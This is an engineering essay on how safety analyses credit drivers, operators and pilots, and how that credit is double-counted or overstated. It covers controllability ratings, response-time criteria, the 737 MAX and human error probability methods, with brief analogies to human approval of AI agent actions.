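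A note to clause 7.4.2.7 can help a reviewer find driver actions that have been counted twice. Under the note, the actions to be specified include those that analysts took credit for in the controllability estimate, and any further actions needed afterwards to comply with the safety goals. The reviewer can compare the two groups and look for an action that appears in both. But notes in ISO 26262 are guidance, and the clause itself doesn't ban using an action twice. The nearest binding rule, clause 6.4.1.2, prohibits the equivalent mistake for equipment, which is using a safety mechanism to lower the ASIL that it will later help to meet. This rule doesn't cover the driver, who is not one of the item's safety mechanisms.

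A similar mistake is easy to make under IEC 61508. Analysts can choose a SIL using a risk graph, a decision tree that branches on the consequence of the event, people's exposure to it, the possibility of avoiding it, and how often it would occur without the safety function. If people could usually avoid the event, the resulting SIL is typically one level lower.

Suppose the tank needs a total risk reduction factor of 500, which would call for a SIL 2 trip. The analyst reasons that an operator who hears the alarm can usually close a hand valve in time, takes the favourable branch, and arrives at SIL 1. The depot then plans a trip with a factor of 50. If the operator fails one time in ten, the trip and the operator together provide the required 50 × 10 = 500. Later, another analyst lists the alarm response as a separate layer worth a factor of 10 and concludes that a trip with a factor of 5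 would be enough. The tank would then have 5 × 10 = 50, a tenth of what it needs. This double counting is easy to overlook when different people do the two studies, because neither study contains an error when read alone.

A company could do the same with an AI agent. It might class the agent's access to a database as low risk because an employee approves every deletion, and so test the agent less thoroughly. If the company then lists that approval in its safety argument as protection against anything the lighter testing missed, it counts the approval twice.

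### When a second claim adds something

A driver can get further credit for an action that analysts didn't assume in their rating. The clearest case is a response to a new warning from the item itself. Analysts who follow clause 6.4.1.2 leave out the item's own safety mechanisms, so such a warning can't have influenced their rating.

Only the improvement counts, however. Suppose 92% of drivers would correct a fault unaided and 97% would do so with a warning. The share who fail drops from 8% to 3%, so the warning reduces failures by a factor of 8 / 3, or about 2.7. Claiming a factor of 33 because only 3% now fail would count the original 92% again. If the system detects only 80% of the faults, and so gives no warning for the rest, the share who fail is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%, and the factor falls to 2.

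How much a warning adds needs to be tested, and it may be very little. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 people for BMW on highways near Phoenix. In Level 2 driving, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and later without one. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted significantly faster with the warning. But every driver could control both drifts, although some steered back so hard that the safety driver helped steady the car.

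On this evidence, a manufacturer could claim that the warning speeds up drivers' reactions, but not that it helps more of them avoid harm. Every participant drove with the warning before driving without it, so practice may have hidden part of its effect. More importantly, the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and traffic was light. This excluded the cases where a warning should help most, when the driver is looking elsewhere.

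A further claim can also rest on a different action. If one of two brake circuits fails and a warning lamp comes on, the driver has time to think and only needs to take the car to a garage for repair. Analysts who rated a sudden loss of braking would have considered the driver's emergency reaction, which is a separate task. The two responses still depend on the same person, so somebody who ignores lamps may also be slow in an emergency. At the tank, leaving the yard is a different action from closing the valve, but the people who leave and the operator both depend on the alarm working.

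### When the driver disengages

A controllability class applies to the drivers the analysts had in mind. If they tested attentive drivers, the class is weak evidence of how people would respond once they have stopped paying attention because the car normally steers itself. Suppose 95% of attentive drivers correct a fault but only 60% of inattentive ones do, and a driver is inattentive a quarter of the time. The overall share of drivers who correct it is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 60% ≈ 86%. The fault therefore belongs in C3 instead of C2, and at S3 and E4 the item needs ASIL D.

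Drivers may also misunderstand their role. In interviews after the Phoenix drives, 8 of the 18 drivers said that the system was responsible for the driving. Seven of the eight had never used such a system before. They still grabbed the wheel when the car drifted, so the misunderstanding didn't show in their behavior. But the drives lasted less than an hour, which is too short to tell whether it would show after a year of uneventful commuting.

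Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. Someone who has to correct the car every few minutes has much more reason to watch it than someone who hasn't had to for months. If a software update makes failures ten times rarer but the share that drivers miss rises from 5% to 50%, just as many failures lead to harm as before. A manufacturer that keeps the old controllability class after such an update will wrongly believe the car has become ten times safer.

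### When the driver disappears

Schildbach notes that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 from automation Level 3 upwards, where the system does the driving, because the person in the car may be unable to control it. New parts therefore need higher ASILs. Old parts are a greater problem because engineers developed them assuming that somebody would be driving.

*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes what happens when a company fits self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The carmaker rated the car's components assuming a competent driver, so the self-driving equipment has to do everything that driver would have done in response to a malfunction. The paper's examples include pressing hard on the brake pedal after the power assistance fails, and bringing the car to a stop by whatever light there is after the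 headlights fail at speed.

Suppose the car's maker rated the loss of brake assistance C1, because nearly everyone would press harder. At S3 and E4, this gives ASIL B. Without a driver, the same failure would be C3 and call for ASIL D, but the car still has the ASIL B component. The self-driving equipment can compensate only if it detects the loss and can push the pedal hard enough. Its designers may not know that it needs to do this, because the rating is in another company's files.

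Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining these assumptions or reconstructing them. If neither is possible, they advise a careful design team to analyse how each vehicle component could fail and to treat defects reported in comparable production cars as credible malfunctions. Such defects include unwanted acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

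Mohan (2018) points out in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* that manufacturers usually rely on the driver to deal with failures that nobody anticipated. Analysts never rated these failures, so they never counted the driver's responses to them, and even a complete list of assumptions would leave those responses out.

Office software contains the same kind of hidden assumption. An "Are you sure?" box before a deletion protects the data only if whoever clicks it stops to consider the question. If an AI agent clicks "yes" as a routine step, that protection is lost, even though nobody has changed the program.

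### A rating for the vehicle's own fallback

If the car has to do what the driver did, engineers could rate the car's ability to do it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposed such a rating, called transferability. It measures the vehicle's ability to pass control safely from its main driving system to a fallback, and to reach a safe state or a minimal risk condition, such as a standstill on the shoulder, before a fault can cause harm. Three of the six people who wrote the paper work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, though it presents their individual views.

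| Class | The vehicle's fallback |
|---|---|
| T0 | Seamless, with full redundancy and no interruption |
| T1 | Reliable, but with reduced functions |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain, possibly only a stop in the lane |
| T3 | None, or none that the vehicle can achieve in the situation |

Unlike the controllability classes, T0 to T3 have no percentages. Shinde and colleagues want engineers to set thresholds for each type of vehicle and environment, and to assign the class from the lower confidence bound of the measured success rate. Each claim must state the conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, the definition of failure and the number of tests.

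They also separate designed from achievable transferability. The designed class follows from the architecture, and the achievable class is determined by tests in a particular situation. The gap is the achievable class number minus the designed one, so a positive gap means the evidence falls short of the design. A truck that can pull onto the shoulder after a computer fault may have a designed class of T1. If roadworks block the shoulder, it may only be able to stop in its lane, which is T2, so the gap is 1. The manufacturer then has to qualify the claim, test further, or keep the truck off such roads. With a gap of 2 or more, the claim is invalid for that situation unless the manufacturer changes the design or the permitted conditions.

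This distinction would be just as useful for a human fallback. On paper, a trained operator who has one clear alarm to handle and is free to act may merit a factor of 10, but the same operator may not merit it when forty alarms are sounding. A safety argument that gives only the factor of 10 leaves out this difference.

A second rating, predictability, measures how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle, from P0 (best) to P3. Shinde and colleagues combine it with transferability into one class on the same 0 to 3 scale as controllability. They start with the transferability number, add 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, and cap the total at 3. For example, a T1 vehicle with P2 predictability gets a 2. They describe this formula as illustrative and list two alternatives.

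The proposal is not part of ISO 26262. ISO lists the 2018 edition of Part 3 as due for revision, but the committee may not adopt the idea. Shinde and colleagues call their classes non-normative. They want the combined class to appear beside the ordinary controllability rating as supplementary evidence, and do not propose a lower ASIL for vehicles with a good fallback.

They have trouble keeping to this, because they write that the combined class should inform the choice of controllability class, and a better controllability class lowers the ASIL. If a good fallback moved a fault from C3 to C1, the ASIL would drop by two levels because of a mechanism inside the item. Clause 6.4.1.2 does not allow that reduction unless the fallback is a separate and independent system.

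Shinde and colleagues address double counting more directly than the clauses on the driver do. Engineers who credit a fallback in the controllability rating may not credit it again as a safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL, unless the item definition includes the fallback's availability and the assumptions about the hazardous event justify it. Because manufacturers write their own item definitions, a reviewer would have to look closely at any use of this exception.

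The number of tests needed is another limit. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback works at least 99% of the time, which is the figure for C1, a manufacturer needs about 300 independent tests without a failure. Those tests cover one type of fault under one set of conditions, so testing the truck with the shoulder blocked requires a new series.

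## Whether the person has time to act

An operator who closes the right valve after the tank has overflowed has protected nothing, and neither has a driver who steers back once the car has hit the barrier. Any credit for a person therefore depends on a comparison of times:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the equipment to take effect < time available

The time available runs from when the person is called to the last moment when harm can still be prevented. The time the person needs should be shorter than this by some margin, because both times are estimates.

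Analysts can easily forget the time the equipment takes to act. A motorised valve on a large pipe may take a couple of minutes to close, and fuel keeps flowing in the meantime. An analyst who has already set the deadline earlier to allow for this would count the closing time twice by also adding it to the left side.

### Process safety time and fault tolerant time interval

Under IEC 61511, process safety time runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. The ISO 26262 counterpart, the fault tolerant time interval, runs from a fault in the item to the earliest possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Both depend on the physics of the process or vehicle and are the same whether a person or a machine responds.

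The person usually has less than the full process safety time to act. Suppose a level gauge sticks during a transfer and the tank would overflow an hour later. If a separate high-level alarm sounds after 20 minutes, the process safety time is 60 minutes but the operator has only 40. In a car, the whole interval may be two seconds. If the electronics take 0.3 seconds to detect the fault and sound a warning, the driver has 1.7 seconds, and the steering needs part of that to move the car.

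Bridges, the president of a process safety consultancy, sets a stricter limit in the conference paper *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017). The maximum allowable response time starts when the level reaches the alarm setting, and the operator must have finished responding and be in a safe place by the time it ends. Bridges usually wants this time to be no more than half the process safety time. It should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant.

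### The tank alarm in minutes

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 500 square metres and receives 600 cubic metres of fuel an hour. The level rises 1.2 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres a minute. If the alarm is set 80 centimetres below the rim, the tank overflows 40 minutes after the level reaches the setting. Bridges counts the process safety time from that point, which makes the maximum allowable response time 20 minutes.

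Bridges compares this limit with the sum of detection, decision and response times. Experienced staff estimate the detection and response times. The decision time is a fixed value for each type of task, because people's estimates of it varied too much. It is 5 minutes for an unambiguous alarm in a staffed control room with a simple process, and 10 minutes if the operator has to work out the cause in a complex unit. Both figures assume that the operator has an aid such as a troubleshooting guide. A response that requires diagnosing a novel fault gets no credit in a layer of protection analysis.

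In the table below, the decision time is Bridges's and the other times are invented for illustration.

| Step | Button in the control room | Hand valve in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and alarm respond | 1 min | 1 min |
| The operator notices | 1 min | 1 min |
| The operator diagnoses and decides | 5 min | 5 min |
| The operator acts | 1 min | 14 min (8 to walk there, 6 to turn the valve) |
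| The motorised valve closes | 2 min | none |
| Total | 10 min | 21 min |
| Compared with the limit of 20 min | 10 min to spare | 1 min too long |

The hand valve fails the test even though the operator should finish 19 minutes before the overflow. The depot could set the alarm 10 centimetres lower, which would give 45 minutes to the overflow and a limit of 22.5 minutes for the operator to finish. But an alarm set lower is more likely to sound during ordinary filling, and operators who hear it every week may stop hurrying.

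The result also holds for only one flow rate. If the depot doubles the rate to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows after 20 minutes and the limit falls to 10 minutes. Using the button then takes the full 10 minutes, even though the alarm, the procedure and the operator are the same.

Without an alarm, detection can take longer than the rest of the response. If operators can notice a problem only on their rounds, and the rounds are every four hours, Bridges sets the detection time at four hours or more. Such rounds get no credit as a safeguard for the tank.

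Bridges prefers to check the estimates with drills, in which a correct response that takes too long counts as a failure. Time pressure also makes errors more likely, so several methods for estimating human error probabilities use time as an input.

### What nuclear regulators require

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* that engineered safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator. The period starts when instruments first indicate that protective action is needed. A tank operator with 20 minutes to act would have to respond within that period, so the depot would normally need an automatic trip.

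In the United States, the equivalent standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its time intervals are the minimums that a plant's design must provide before analysts may credit an operator's action, according to the scope of the 1994 edition (reproduced by GlobalSpec). They are not meant as estimates of how fast operators work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains that the standard also restricts credit to cases where one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The NRC used the standard to judge claims that credited operator actions, but allowed plants to use other intervals if their analyses considered human performance.

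The NRC never managed to set a simple time rule for operator actions. Its *Item B-17* recounts an effort, begun in 1978, to set a time criterion for these actions and decide which of them to automate. As inputs to a cost estimate, the staff assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. The staff called the uncertainties very large.

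In 1995, NRC staff proposed to close the issue by endorsing the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that it could not review the standard's technical basis, according to a later letter published by the NRC. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time manual actions require.

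Instead of a fixed threshold, the NRC now asks for a demonstration. In its review guidance, NRC (2016) sets no time beyond which an operator action needs no evaluation, and describes four phases:

1. Analysts work out the time available from the plant's response and the time required from a documented sequence of actions. The sequence may use only alarms and controls that would still work during the event.
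2. A separate group checks the estimate, for example with walkthroughs, mockups or a partial simulator.
3. Operating crews perform the action in real time on a full simulator of the plant.
4. The plant monitors whether operators keep the ability, because equipment, procedures and training change.

The margin must cover the uncertainty in the analysis. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. At the tank, suppose the operator might first close the neighbouring tank's valve and need 6 minutes to notice and correct this. The button response then takes 10 + 6 = 16 minutes, which is within the 20-minute limit.

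If the time available exceeds the time required for the action by less than 30 minutes, the NRC's reviewers look more closely, and the preliminary check should use at least two methods. This margin differs from ONR's 30 minutes, which start when protection is first needed.

To pass the simulator phase, the crews' mean time must not exceed the estimate from the first phase. Each crew's time, plus the margin, must also be shorter than the time available, so a fast crew can't compensate for a slow one. If no manual strategy passes, the NRC advises the plant to consider automation.

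A 1997 inspection at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey provides an example of a weak demonstration that operators have time to act. After a loss of coolant, operators had to switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to recirculated water. The switchover involved more than ten manual actions, and the plant's new procedure assumed operators would take 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small pipe break. In the worst case, a valve would fail to close automatically, giving operators extra work. The plant's simulator could not model that failure, so nobody had timed crews responding to it. The analysis also left out credible operator errors, and the NRC found the change inadequately justified.

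### The operator as backup for digital protection

A common-cause failure can disable several protection channels at once, for instance because they all run the same faulty software. Under NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), a plant may then credit an operator as the diverse backup. The reviewer should accept the manual action if the application meets four criteria:

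- A human factors process, such as the one above, has shown the action to be feasible and reliable.
- The equipment that supports the action is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.
- The operator can reach this equipment during the event, and it works under the conditions then.
- The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

The action must also come soon enough to mitigate the event. To meet this second criterion, the operator's controls should connect downstream of anything the common fault could disable, because a command sent through the failed software would not take effect in time.

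The NRC allows best-estimate analysis, which uses realistic assumptions, for these failures because it regards them as beyond the events that a plant's design must ordinarily withstand. Realistic assumptions usually produce a longer estimate of the time available than pessimistic ones, so an action may qualify here that would not qualify for a more likely accident. Plants may deviate from the guidance, but they must explain how their alternative meets the regulations.

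### Takeover times in automated driving

Drivers have only seconds to act, while reactor operators have minutes. In the BMW test near Phoenix, Witt and colleagues found that the attentive drivers took between 0.417 and 1.435 seconds to react to the drifts. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 45 metres in the longest of these times.

The time a person has to act depends on which event counts as harm. Several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel before they got back into their lane, but Witt and colleagues still count the drifts as controllable because the shoulder was wide enough. Ellims and Monkhouse set the limit for their wheel motor at the edge of the lane, and under that limit the same drivers would have been too late.

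A driver who has been reading has to put down the book, look up and work out what is happening. The largest overview of such handovers is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019). The mean takeover times in these studies averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or had a visual task, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that drivers busy with another task took over less well.

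Some individuals are slower than those means suggest. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds without another task and 6.1 seconds while reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers could surely have been faster, since nothing forced them to hurry. Their times are still relevant, because a driver who doesn't realise that a real emergency is urgent won't hurry either.

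For a safety argument, the share of people who miss the deadline matters more than the mean takeover time. Suppose drivers have 7 seconds to take over, and their takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If drivers watching the road have a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, their mean is 2.8 seconds and about 2% are too late. If drivers who are reading have a median of 3.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, their mean is 4.2 seconds, still well below 7, but about 12% are too late.

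An extra 1.4 seconds in the mean multiplied the failures by six. Under ISO 26262, the first group would be in class C2 and the second in C3. Zhang and colleagues found that means and standard deviations tend to rise together, so anything that slows the average driver probably also lengthens the tail of slow responses.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds in an ordinary handover before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is more than three times Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time, yet Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver would have missed it. The rule still works for such a driver because the car doesn't depend on the driver responding.

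### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

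Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary.

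According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), "immediately" in the assessment was based on guidance that assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing also had evidence that a slower response could be dangerous. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic.

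This resembles the controllability rating in a car, since the expected human response lowered the severity class and made the design requirements less strict. MCAS used data from only one sensor at a time. Aviation rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic rating should have ruled that design out.

The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced only the unwanted stabiliser movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. A faulty sensor also sets off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore had to work out which of several alarms mattered, a task the test pilots did not face. Two decades earlier, the simulator at Salem had also left out the failure that made the task hard.

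The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which the same fault occurred. The three crews responded differently, and none matched the assumptions consistently. The crew on the earlier flight eventually cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. This shows that the task was possible, but it doesn't show that any crew would do it in four seconds.

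The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make manufacturers consider how all the alerts in a failure affect pilots' recognition and response, and that it develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots' behavior. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, directed the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments for significant changes to existing airliner designs, and to make manufacturers hand over the underlying data and assumptions. The act also required new airliners to have a crew alerting system that helps pilots set priorities before they could be certified, though Congress later conditionally exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions. The FAA issued a revised rule on system safety assessments in August 2024.

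"Realistic" still needs a definition. If a manufacturer replaces the four-second assumption with the mean from a better simulator test, about half the crews may still take longer than assumed. The NRC's test is a better model because it requires every crew to finish in time, although a handful of crews is too few to reliably reveal a failure that affects one crew in a hundred.

### When the harmful action takes seconds

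An AI agent can delete a database in two seconds. If it notifies the employee as it starts, the employee has two seconds to read the message, understand it and press stop. Even the attentive drivers near Phoenix, who had nothing to read and only had to grab the wheel, needed up to 1.4 seconds. Training can't ensure a response within two seconds, because an employee in a meeting may take an hour to reply, and one who has gone home may reply the next morning.

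A stop button can still limit harm that accumulates. An agent that deletes 20 files a second takes 50 seconds to delete 1,000, so an employee who stops it after 30 seconds saves 400 files. But the stop comes too late if the only important file was the first one deleted.

Requiring approval before an action changes how much time the person has, because the agent waits for an answer. If it waits indefinitely and nothing gets worse in the meantime, an answer after three hours is as good as one after three seconds. If the software lets the agent proceed after ten minutes without a reply, the person has ten minutes to respond.

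Suppose an agent proceeds if it gets no reply within ten minutes, and 70% of replies arrive in that time. Even if the approvers make no mistakes, the approval step then fails on 30% of harmful requests, which is three times the PFD of 0.1 that a factor of 10 requires. The median reply time might still be only four minutes, so the company needs to know how often replies miss the ten-minute limit, including at night, on holidays and on days when the only approver is ill.

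## Estimating the probability that the person fails

An operator who has enough time may still misread the alarm or press the wrong button. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability of such an error. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make one. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, give an example from a chemical site where, over six years, operators started up four processes 17 times and worked through 983 procedure steps in total. The operating group noted seven errors, four of which could have led to an accident. The estimated HEP is therefore 7 / 983, or about 0.007 per step.

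Analysts often use a human error probability (HEP) where they would use a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for hardware, because both are multiplied by the frequency of demands. Chambers had reason to question this substitution. Unlike a valve's PFD, an HEP usually doesn't account for the time since the last test, and it is the same for a new recruit as for a veteran.

Few sites have had enough real alarms to estimate the probability of a failed response from their own records. If a tank has one real alarm every ten years, a century of records contains only ten responses. Borrowing a figure from elsewhere is also risky because, as Embrey and Henderson warn, an HEP from a nuclear power station may not apply in an oil refinery, where operators work under different pressures. Most analysts therefore estimate the figure using human reliability analysis (HRA), for which three methods are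 especially common.

### THERP: adding up the steps

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an HEP for each step, adjusts it for the working conditions, and draws a tree that branches into success and failure at every step. If an error in any step ruins the task, and the steps are independent, then

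HEP of the task = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For small probabilities this is close to the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. The handbook also has formulas for dependent steps, which the next section covers, and it lets the analyst reduce the total where a colleague or a later step would catch the error.

The first five values below come from Bridges and Clark's slightly amended version of the handbook's figures for skipped steps. The last comes from the Energy Institute's briefing note *Human reliability analysis* (2011).

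| Error | HEP |
|---|---|
| Skips an item on a list of up to 10, ticking items off correctly | 0.001 |
| Skips an item on a longer list, ticking items off correctly | 0.003 |
| Skips an item on a list of up to 10, without ticking items off | 0.003 |
| Skips an item on a longer list, without ticking items off | 0.01 |
| Skips an item when a written procedure exists but isn't in use | 0.05 |
| Picks the wrong control from similar ones that only labels tell apart | 0.003 |

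The last value has an error factor of 3, so the analyst may multiply or divide it by up to 3 if conditions are worse or better than average. This gives a range from 0.001 to 0.009.

Diagnosis errors are estimated separately because they depend mainly on the time available. The handbook's standard curve gives a control room crew a 0.1 probability of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes, 0.01 within 20 minutes and 0.001 within 30. If the depot operator has 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and then has to press one of several similar buttons, the HEP is about 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013, which is near the low end of the SIL 1 band. If the depot pumps twice as fast, the operator has only 10 minutes and the HEP is about 0.1 + 0.003 = 0.103, which is just above the band.

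Bridges and Clark point out that the curve assumes no other alarms, at least yearly practice, and a nuclear control room where several operators could respond. Many chemical plants have fewer people at the panel. In THERP's table for alarm response, the failure probability rises from 0.0001 for a single alarm to 0.25 per alarm when more than forty sound close together.

### HEART: a base value and its multipliers

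Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quicker method. The analyst doesn't split the task into steps but assigns it to one of nine generic types, each with its own error probability. Then the analyst picks the conditions that make errors more likely, from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum multiplier M, and the analyst judges what proportion A of its full effect applies, from 0 to 1:

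HEP = value for the task type × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

If a condition is absent, A is 0 and its bracket equals 1. If the condition applies fully, its bracket equals M. A result above 1 counts as certain failure.

Take an operator who answers the tank alarm by pressing a button. In Williams's table, a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs relatively little skill has an HEP of 0.02. Suppose the operator is slightly short of time, and the alarm is slightly hard to pick out from the noise of the control room. The list of conditions in a review of human factors methods by HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre, gives a maximum of 11 for a shortage of time and 10 for a low signal-to-noise ratio. If the analyst sets the proportions at 0.2 and 0.1:

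- time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3
- weak signal: (10 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9
- HEP = 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 = 0.114

The operator's estimated probability of failure started well inside the SIL 1 band, but two mild problems moved it out of the band, even before counting sensor and valve failures.

The proportions are judgements, though. If the analyst had set the time shortage at 0.1, the HEP would be 0.02 × 2 × 1.9 = 0.076, and the operator would be back in the band. The HEP leaves the band when this proportion exceeds about 0.16. Nobody can observe whether a shortage of time has 10% or 20% of its full effect, and HFIDTC reports that analysts have little published guidance on the proportions and set them very differently. The base value is also uncertain. Williams gives bounds of 0.007 and 0.045 for this type of task, which give HEPs of 0.04 and 0.26 when multiplied by the original factors.

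Even looking up the base value can go wrong. In HFIDTC's copy of the task table, some descriptions are one row out of place, so 0.02 appears beside the task of restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking. The correct value is 0.003, which the Energy Institute uses in an example about moving a container by crane. An analyst using HFIDTC's copy would start with a value almost seven times too high.

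In the crane example, the analysts judged that time pressure had half of its maximum effect, which gave a multiplier of 6 and an HEP of 0.003 × 6 = 0.018. They decided that 18 errors in 1,000 lifts over a production area were too many and recommended relieving the time pressure. HEART suits this use because it shows which condition is worth changing. An example in HFIDTC's review raises the same 0.003 to 0.27. The largest factor, 6, is for making people unlearn an old technique that worked on the opposite principle.

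### Where the multipliers come from

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against newer research. They searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, raised the multipliers of the other six, and added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Distraction multiplies errors by up to 4. Errors are up to 2.4 times as frequent at the worst hour, around three in the morning, as at the best, around four in the afternoon.

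This is a serious effort, but "unchanged" means that new evidence supported the old figure for some conditions, and only that nothing new contradicted it for others. The maximum multipliers also rest partly on judgement about how the data cluster and what the worst case would be. Williams invented the method, so he had a stake in the outcome, and his company funded the work jointly with HSE.

Published multipliers for tiredness differ widely. Bell and Williams put the effect of lost sleep at 1.2 for every 24 hours, while Bridges and Clark write that fatigue can raise error rates by up to 20 times. For an operator who has missed a night's sleep and hears the alarm at three in the morning, Bell and Williams's figures give a combined multiplier of at most 1.2 × 2.4 ≈ 2.9. A base error probability of 0.02 would rise to 0.058 with that multiplier and to 0.4 with Bridges and Clark's maximum. The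 same operator would therefore qualify for a risk reduction factor of 17 under the first estimate and 2.5 under the second.

### SPAR-H: diagnosis and action

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) describes a third method, which the NRC sponsored for its own risk models. SPAR-H has only two base rates, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, and eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. For each factor, the analyst chooses a level from a short list, and each level has a fixed multiplier.

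HEP = 0.01 × (product of the diagnosis multipliers) + 0.001 × (product of the action multipliers)

With every factor at its normal level, the depot operator's HEP is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. High stress doubles both terms, to give 0.022. Barely adequate time for the diagnosis and poor displays each multiply the first term by 10. A diagnosis that is obvious from the indications divides it by 10.

SPAR-H doesn't use HEART's proportions, but it has large jumps between levels. The operator in the HEART example had slightly too little time and a slightly weak signal. If the analyst rates both as normal, the HEP stays at 0.011. If the analyst rates the time as barely adequate, the HEP rises to 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101. If the analyst also rates the display as poor, the failure probability for the diagnosis alone is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. HEART gave 0.114 for the same operator.

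To keep results below 1, Gertman and colleagues prescribe a correction when three or more factors are worse than normal. With N as the base rate and C as the product of the multipliers:

HEP = N × C / [N × (C − 1) + 1]

If the operator in the last case is also under high stress, C is 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, and the corrected diagnosis HEP is 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67. Adding stress lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.67 because the correction isn't used when there are only two factors. An analyst would hopefully notice this, but the example shows that these formulas are conventions for combining factors, not laws of human behaviour.

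Process plants use similar calculations. Bridges and Clark describe one for an operator who has to cool an overheating tank of monomer with a water spray. They multiply a base rate of 0.01 by 1.57 because the alarm is rare, by 6 for stress, by 5 because the control room has to radio somebody in the field, and by 0.1 because feedback lets them correct a mistake. This gives a failure probability of 0.047. If the control room operator can start the spray directly and watch it on a screen, the communication multiplier falls to 1 and the feedback multiplier to 0.05, which gives 0.005. The remote control and camera therefore reduce the calculated probability of failure tenfold, before an adjustment for general conditions at the site. An improvement is plausible, but its size depends on multipliers that few people have tested in a plant.

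### How well the methods predict

In the 1990s, Kirwan compared estimates by 30 assessors with known error rates. The assessors used THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear industry. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the true values. According to *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors that summarises Kirwan's results, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%.

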